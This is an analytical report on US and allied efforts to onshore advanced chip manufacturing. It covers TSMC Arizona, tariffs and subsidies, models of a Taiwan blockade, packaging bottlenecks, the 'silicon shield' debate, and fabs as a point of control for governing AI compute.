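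The agreement also set a general tariff of 15 percent on Taiwanese goods, but such tariffs later lost their legal basis. The United States replaced them with duties under the Trade Act of 1974, which for Taiwan are 10 percent from 24 July 2026. Taiwanese economists expected little effect on advanced chips, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). Section 232 tariffs rest on a separate law, so the allowances for chipmakers keep their value if the United States imposes a wider chip tariff.

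It had not arrived by early September 2026. The Commerce Department's review of the data-centre exception was due on 1 July, but Stan found that it was still unpublished in late August. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy that would exempt companies that produce in the United States and said others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

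Taxing data-centre chips would make AI computing power more expensive in the United States, which is trying to secure its supply. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that ending the exception would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members include large buyers of these chips, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. A tariff could also apply to chips made in America. Arizona wafers for AI processors have mostly gone to Taiwan for packaging, and a duty on their return would repeat the problem that Khan described in 2021.

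### Subsidy, tariff threat or demand

Subsidies are most plausible as an explanation for the pledge's growth from $12 billion to $65 billion. One increase came just after Congress passed the CHIPS Act and the other when TSMC received its preliminary award, and Liu had said in January 2024 that plans for the second fab depended partly on government incentives. Subsidies do not explain the original announcement, although TSMC may have expected help. TSMC received no new grant for the later increases, but new fabs can still claim the investment tax credit, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before the credit's deadline for starting construction.

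The best evidence that the tariff threat influenced TSMC's investment is from March 2025, when the company announced the extra $100 billion at the White House after Trump had threatened for weeks to tax foreign chips. *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) attributes the July 2026 increase to the January agreement. But the duties in force at the time barely affected TSMC's AI customers, so any pressure had to come from tariffs that might follow.

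TSMC credited its American customers, along with support from federal, state and city governments. The case for demand is strong, since TSMC expects sales to grow by about 44 percent in 2026, and Wei said in July that the gap between supply and demand was "so big" that the company was speeding up new fabs in Taiwan and Japan as well. Construction is also not shifting away from Taiwan, as it should be if tariffs were the main cause.

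Both TSMC and the Commerce Department have reasons to favour their own explanation. Most plausibly, AI demand determined how much TSMC would build, and subsidies and tariff threats influenced where. Demand alone would not have led TSMC to put so much of the work where wafers cost more. The same policies without that demand might have produced output closer to the 20,000 wafers per month planned in 2020. The later pledges are therefore vulnerable to a fall in AI spending, whatever happens to the tariffs.

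### Intel and Samsung in the United States

Intel has the most advanced logic fab in the United States, judging by the name of its process. The fab, Fab 52 in Arizona, began volume production in late 2025 on 18A, which Intel presents as a competitor to 2 nm. Its first products were Intel's own processors. Intel also announced two fabs in Ohio in 2022 and hoped to open them in 2025, but it has delayed the first opening to 2030 or 2031.

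In November 2021 Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, and planned to start production there in the second half of 2024. It missed that date, largely because it lacked customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Taylor, and Samsung then aimed to start production in 2026. Few other large AI customers have chosen an American fab that TSMC doesn't run.

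More customers may follow. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said that several American companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Wei replied that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, run test chips and wait for capacity. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Hunt had reached a similar conclusion. For the rest of the decade, Intel's and Samsung's fabs therefore make the supply of AI computing power more secure mainly where designers have already committed to them.

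### Fabs in allied countries

Many of the new plants in allied countries make older chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. In the table, "leading edge" means 3 nm or 2 nm, the newest nodes in volume production in December 2026.

| Site | Company | Node | Status | Leading edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | TSMC and partners | 12–28 nm | Running since late 2024 | No |
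| Kumamoto, second fab | TSMC and partners | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 | Yes by today's standard |
| Hokkaido, Japan | Rapidus | 2 nm | Prototypes in 2025, production planned for 2027 | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | Includes 3 nm and 2 nm | Running | Yes |
| Dresden, Germany | TSMC and partners | 12–28 nm | Under construction, production planned for late 2027 | No |
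| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | Newer than 3 nm | Cancelled in July 2025 | Would have been |

Japan has made the largest change. TSMC planned its second Kumamoto fab for 6 and 7 nm chips but switched it to 3 nm as AI demand grew. Rapidus, which the Japanese government founded with domestic firms in 2022, is a riskier project because it has never manufactured chips in volume. It licensed its process from IBM.

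Germany offered Intel almost €10 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and dropped it ten months later as its losses grew and it failed to find customers. TSMC's fab in Dresden went ahead because the company's partners there, which include Bosch and Infineon, wanted the older types of chips it will make. The European subsidies may therefore protect carmakers from a shortage, but they add nothing to the supply of AI processors.

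South Korea already had leading-edge fabs, and the United States now competes with it for Korean chipmakers' next ones. The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026) describes these companies as caught between commitments at home and the need to build American plants to reduce their exposure to tariffs. If Samsung builds a fab in Texas instead of Pyeongtaek, it adds to American capacity without increasing the allies' total.

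### How much remains in Taiwan

At the end of 2026, all of TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm wafers come from Taiwan. Those two nodes brought in 41 percent of the company's wafer sales in the third quarter, according to 张's transcript, and the 5 nm family, which includes Arizona's 4 nm chips, another 28 percent. Taiwan's share of world capacity for advanced chips is lower because Samsung and Intel also make them elsewhere. A 2024 forecast by BCG and SIA has Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 10 nm falling from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2032, and the United States' share rising from zero to 28 percent.

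TSMC plans to build most of its new capacity in Taiwan. In October 2026 it said that it would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years and 5 or 6 abroad, which means about 30 percent of the new plants would be overseas. The Arizona Commerce Authority says that Arizona will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once all the announced fabs are complete. But Wei gave the same figure in April 2025, when TSMC's Arizona pledge was $165 billion. The pledge has since grown by $100 billion, so either TSMC's expansion in Taiwan has kept pace or the agency repeated an old estimate.

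Taiwan's government also limits which chip technology companies may move abroad. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad. Officials later described the rule as "N-2", meaning that overseas fabs should stay two generations behind the newest node in Taiwan. Producing 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027 would meet that standard only if A16 counts as a separate generation from 2 nm.

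TSMC's production in Arizona trails its production in Taiwan by four or five years at each node. TSMC began making 5 nm chips in Taiwan in 2020 and their 4 nm relatives in Arizona in late 2024. For 3 nm the dates are late 2022 and the third quarter of 2027, and for 2 nm they are late 2025 and the end of the decade. The delay matters less for AI processors than for smartphone chips, because AI processors usually adopt a node later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process, and the company showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025. Their successor, Rubin, needs 3 nm, which TSMC cannot make in Arizona until 2027.

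American officials have set higher targets than the construction plans imply, but the percentages do not all describe the same thing:

| Figure | Source | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2030 | Raimondo, 2024 | World production of leading-edge logic chips |
| 28% in 2032 | BCG and SIA, 2024 | World capacity for logic below 10 nm |
| About 30%, no date | Arizona Commerce Authority, 2026 | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below |
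| 40% | Lutnick, January 2026 | Taiwan's whole chip supply chain and production |
| 50% | Lutnick, December 2026 | Chips used in the United States |

In February 2026, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called the 40 percent target impossible. Meeting it would require moving suppliers and packaging firms as well as fabs, while the 13 new plants in Taiwan expand the industry there.

The 50 percent target is vaguer. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026) reports Lutnick's claim that the domestic share was below 2 percent when Trump took office. That is hard to believe for all chips, since the United States had about a tenth of world manufacturing capacity, but it could be roughly right for advanced chips. For advanced chips, the target's difficulty depends on who counts as an American user. If the United States consumes a quarter of leading-edge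 chips, as Hunt assumed, half of its demand is an eighth of world output, which the Arizona plan could cover. But North American companies account for about three quarters of TSMC's sales. Half of their demand would be more than 37 percent of TSMC's output, which is more than the completed Arizona site would make.

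## What would happen to AI compute if Taiwan's output stopped

Fabs outside Taiwan would matter most in a crisis that cut off those on the island. Researchers have studied such a crisis with a tabletop exercise and economic models of a blockade and a war. None of these studies estimates how much AI compute the world would lose, but they indicate how quickly a shortage would begin and how little other plants could relieve it.

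### An exercise without good options

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran while Congress was still debating the CHIPS Act. Three groups took part: executive branch officials, people from Congress and representatives of industries that use chips. The groups separately chose their responses to a crisis, then met to compare them. RAND's staff scripted the actions of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world, and judged whether the responses would work.

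The simulated crisis began in 2025 with a Chinese "quarantine", in which China inspected all cargo entering and leaving Taiwan and banned the island from exporting high-end chips to the United States. The players then faced two scenarios. In one, Taiwan agreed to unification and China took over the fabs without interrupting production. In the other, Taiwan refused and stopped exporting high-end chips to anyone. China responded by cutting off the island's fuel imports, and Taiwan's chip production fell to zero.

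When China took over working fabs, the industry players wanted to keep buying from them and saw American restrictions as the greater danger to their business, while the government players wanted restrictions at once. They agreed only when production stopped, and both then wanted the government to ration chips. Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough replacement capacity, even on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. Until then, they would have to give in to China, endure a long depression or fight.

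The rules excluded fighting, so the exercise cannot show whether the United States would have fought. Nobody played China or the allies, and RAND did no detailed economic modelling to support its forecast of a depression. The exercise is better evidence of how little officials knew in 2022, since many players were surprised by the dependence on Taiwan and first asked for more analysis.

### The economic models

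Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a year-long blockade and a year-long war between the United States and China. It estimated the chip shortage, traced its effect through industries that use chips, and added losses from trade and financial markets.

| Change in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Production in other industries that use chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
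| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |

These results depend on the assumption that production falls in line with the supply of chips. The assumption is reasonable, since a car that lacks one chip cannot leave the factory, but stockpiles would reduce the loss, and a lack of substitutes for some chips would increase it. If all production that depends on chips stopped, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP. Bloomberg Economics considers both scenarios unlikely for now and expects a real blockade to last well under a year. Its capacity data are from 2024, so they leave out nearly everything TSMC Arizona has made.

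In an earlier version of the model, reprinted in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, a key uncertainty was how much of Taiwan's output other countries could replace. Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission addressed that question in a November 2023 staff paper. They estimated that a major disruption would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by 59 percent, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025). American chip production would rise by 5 percent at most, because a fab cannot quickly add capacity. The average price is a poor guide to the supply of AI processors, because if only Taiwan can finish a particular chip, buyers could not get it even by paying 59 percent more.

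In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a confidential report that estimated a larger loss, 11 percent of US output, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. The association gained from concern about Taiwan, but it commissioned the report for its own members.

These figures describe whole economies and understate the loss to AI. Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan's output would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips. The loss of AI processors would be closer to total, because TSMC makes nearly all of them and its customers cannot quickly move to Samsung or Intel.

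### Why growth would suffer first

During a blockade of Taiwan, AI companies could keep training and serving models on processors already installed outside the island. But they would lose new deliveries, and Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks.

The size of that loss depends on how fast the stock of chips would otherwise have grown. Suppose it multiplies by *g* each year, and that a crisis stops all new supply without damaging any installed chips. After *n* years:

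*actual stock ÷ stock without the crisis = 1 ÷ gⁿ*

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says production of AI compute has been growing more than threefold a year. If the total stock would also have tripled each year, then one year after a cutoff the world would have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years a ninth. If the stock would only have doubled each year, the shares would be a half and a quarter. Doubling may be more realistic for the next few years, because AI chips are starting to use up TSMC's total capacity on some production lines.

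A small supply of chips from outside Taiwan would sustain only a little of the growth in AI compute. When the stock triples in a year, new chips add twice the existing stock. If plants elsewhere could deliver a tenth of those chips, the stock would grow by 20 percent instead of 200.

The industry would enter a cutoff with no spare capacity. TSMC's 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has delayed maintenance, and customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. Renting an H100, an Nvidia processor from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to CNAS. Companies already respond to the shortage by limiting use, raising prices, training smaller models or cutting research. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot get enough memory for new servers. A cutoff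 would force more companies to take such measures.

Martin and colleagues reject stockpiling as a precaution because firms design high-end chips for specific products. But Ford, in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, wants the government to encourage stockpiles and larger inventories. AI processors suit his proposal better than most advanced chips, since many buyers use the same few models. However, stored processors lose value as newer models appear, and storing them during a shortage keeps them from companies that could be using them.

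Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI development would suffer far more than Chinese AI development, because the West's advantage rests on Taiwanese chips. They therefore want more AI chips made at home. Bloomberg's estimates show China losing more GDP than the West, but China could suffer the larger recession and still narrow the gap in AI. How fast it did so would depend on its own chip production, which CNAS describes as limited in quantity and quality. American companies would also keep their larger existing stock of chips.

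### Wafers, packaging and memory

A shortage of wafers, packaging or high-bandwidth memory is enough to hold back the production of AI processors:

*finished processors = the smallest of the numbers that the available wafers, packaging and memory would allow*

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. They give the number of processors per month that each input outside Taiwan could support.

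| Situation outside Taiwan | Wafers | Packaging | Memory | Finished processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona wafers, all packaging in Taiwan | 100,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Twice as many wafers | 200,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
| A small packaging plant | 100,000 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 30,000 |
| A large packaging plant | 100,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, with war disrupting memory | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

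The top row is close to the actual situation of Nvidia's Arizona-made chips in 2026. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that crucial packaging steps for Blackwell still took place offshore. TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced chip packaging, according to a New York Times report summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). Arizona wafers that have to go to Taiwan for packaging add nothing to the supply of AI processors during a blockade.

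In a blockade, packaging would immediately become the tightest constraint, but market conditions give little warning of this. CNAS names logic wafers and memory as the tightest constraints in 2026 and repeats an industry description of packaging as "tight but easing". Packaging has eased because TSMC expanded its capacity, most of it in Taiwan. Chip designers have had little commercial reason to pay for packaging elsewhere, despite warnings about relying on Taiwan. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* reports that national security officials told executives at Apple, AMD and Qualcomm in secret briefings that China could cut off supply.

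TSMC is due to open a packaging plant in Arizona before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging contractor, broke ground on a campus there in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but nearly every major AI processor uses TSMC's own packaging method, CoWoS, and a designer would probably need to rework and requalify a product before another company could package it. Until one of these plants can package Nvidia's chips in volume, adding packaging capacity outside Taiwan would do more for American supply in a blockade than adding another wafer fab.

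Once the packaging exists, the government or the market could also redirect wafers to AI chips. AI companies have expanded by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's capacity, so some of the Arizona wafers that now go to Apple could become Blackwell processors without a new fab. Arizona couldn't make Rubin processors until its 3 nm line is running.

Memory depends less on Taiwan, because its main suppliers are South Korean and American. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. But if a blockade stopped most processor production, there would be more than enough memory for the few processors other countries could finish. A war could also disrupt the memory supply. In its model of a war, Bloomberg Economics assumes damage to port capacity in South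 Korea and Japan and estimates that South Korea's economy would shrink by 23 percent.

War would also threaten the supplies that keep American fabs running. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many chip tools, but the United States imports lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and other equipment from Tokyo Electron. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of blank silicon wafers, and Shin-Etsu, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important suppliers of photoresists, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and the lack of one can stop production. An installed lithography machine can run for years with spare parts and service, but a fab uses up photoresist and wafers every day. Disrupted shipping from Japan would therefore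 affect fabs in Arizona sooner than a halt in sales of new Dutch machines would.

### The silicon shield

Onshoring might also make the crisis itself more likely. Many people describe Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", and the worry about moving it abroad rests on three premises:

1. China hesitates to attack because its own economy would suffer if the fabs stopped.
2. The United States is more willing to defend Taiwan because American companies need the fabs.
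3. Advanced fabs elsewhere reduce that need and so weaken the protection.

Ford argues that Beijing wants Taiwan for political and strategic reasons and that chips will matter little in a decision to use force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, makes the same argument and adds that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using overseas foundries for advanced chips. Beijing would have little reason to consider such a ban if it wanted Taiwan for its fabs.

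This is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC. It is weaker evidence that the fabs do not deter China, because a government with political reasons to invade can still be deterred by the economic damage. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses 8.9 percent of GDP, largely because chip supplies are disrupted. But that loss shrinks as China learns to manage without Taiwanese chips, and it would shrink even if TSMC built nothing in Arizona.

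Much of the American dispute is about what the United States should do. Ford wants the decision to rest on values and strategic interests, and he supports domestic fabs as an "insurance policy" that would leave a president free to decide on that basis. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that a great-power war would do far more harm than the loss of chips. Goldstein (2026) gives a similar warning in his title, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. These arguments do not establish what a president would do if American AI companies were about to lose their supply.

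Dependence could push that president to fight, because the United States would have more at stake, or to settle quickly so that the fabs can reopen. In RAND's exercise, one of the few ways to restore supply was to stop supporting Taiwan's resistance, and the players representing industry were willing to buy from fabs under Chinese control. Martin and colleagues conclude that Taiwan's dominance in chips makes the island more vulnerable. They want TSMC to spread its production because they expect allies to support Taiwan more readily once doing so no longer risks a depression.

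Defense Priorities also wants the United States to diversify its chip supply, and to ease tensions with Beijing to gain time to do so. People who want to help Taiwan and people who want to stay out of a war both support building fabs abroad. Their main disagreement about the shield is over which policy the new fabs would make easier, and each group expects it to be its own. Neither expectation has been tested, but Taiwan has reason to worry that the fabs would make it easier for the United States to stay out.

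For now, fabs elsewhere do little to weaken Taiwan's protection, because the United States still depends heavily on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American investments may come too late to make a meaningful difference in the AI competition with China. Any loss of protection would come in the 2030s, after packaging and newer nodes had reached Arizona in volume. Military strength can also change deterrence sooner than fabs can. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that too little spending on asymmetric defence (cheap weapons suited to resisting a larger attacker) would be a concern (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

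### Fabs as a point of control

The location of fabs also affects who can regulate AI. In his 2021 brief, Khan proposed that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea monitor exports of AI chips from the fabs that make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) draws on work by Sastry and colleagues (2024) to explain why governments can regulate computing power more easily than other parts of AI. Advanced training takes many chips, large numbers of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and only a few companies supply them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabs.

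New fabs in Arizona add sites to that list but don't add a government, because the United States was already one of Khan's three. But if Rapidus succeeds at 2 nm, or TSMC opens its 3 nm line in Kumamoto, Khan's scheme would need Japan as a fourth member, and one more government could refuse to enforce the rules. This would probably make the scheme only a little harder to carry out, since his plan for export controls on chipmaking equipment already relied on Japan.

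American fabs place more of the supply under US law, but that law already applies to many chips made in Taiwan. CNAS describes a Commerce Department rule that sets conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, even though TSMC makes the chip. Onshoring would mainly give American officials physical access to the plants, so they could inspect production records, check shipments as they leave and, in an emergency, ration the output without asking Taiwan's government.

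*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests monitoring memory production, packaging and lithography machines as well as logic fabs. South Korea and the Netherlands would remain essential to such a system even if every AI wafer came from Arizona.

A crisis could undo Khan's arrangement even if Taiwan's fabs kept running. In RAND's peaceful scenario, China gains over 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. China could then decide who receives those chips, and the United States would control only what American and allied fabs produced. Domestic capacity would then be valuable even if trade continued.

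Moving chip production out of Taiwan could also make an international AI agreement harder to enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that countries with their own chip production could escape controls that rely on today's concentrated supply chain, and the draft treaty raises the concern that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Both concerns are usually about China, but they apply to the United States too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count greater bargaining power among the benefits of domestic production. A country that could make and package its own AI processors would be better protected against a blockade, but its partners would have less power to hold it to limits it had accepted.
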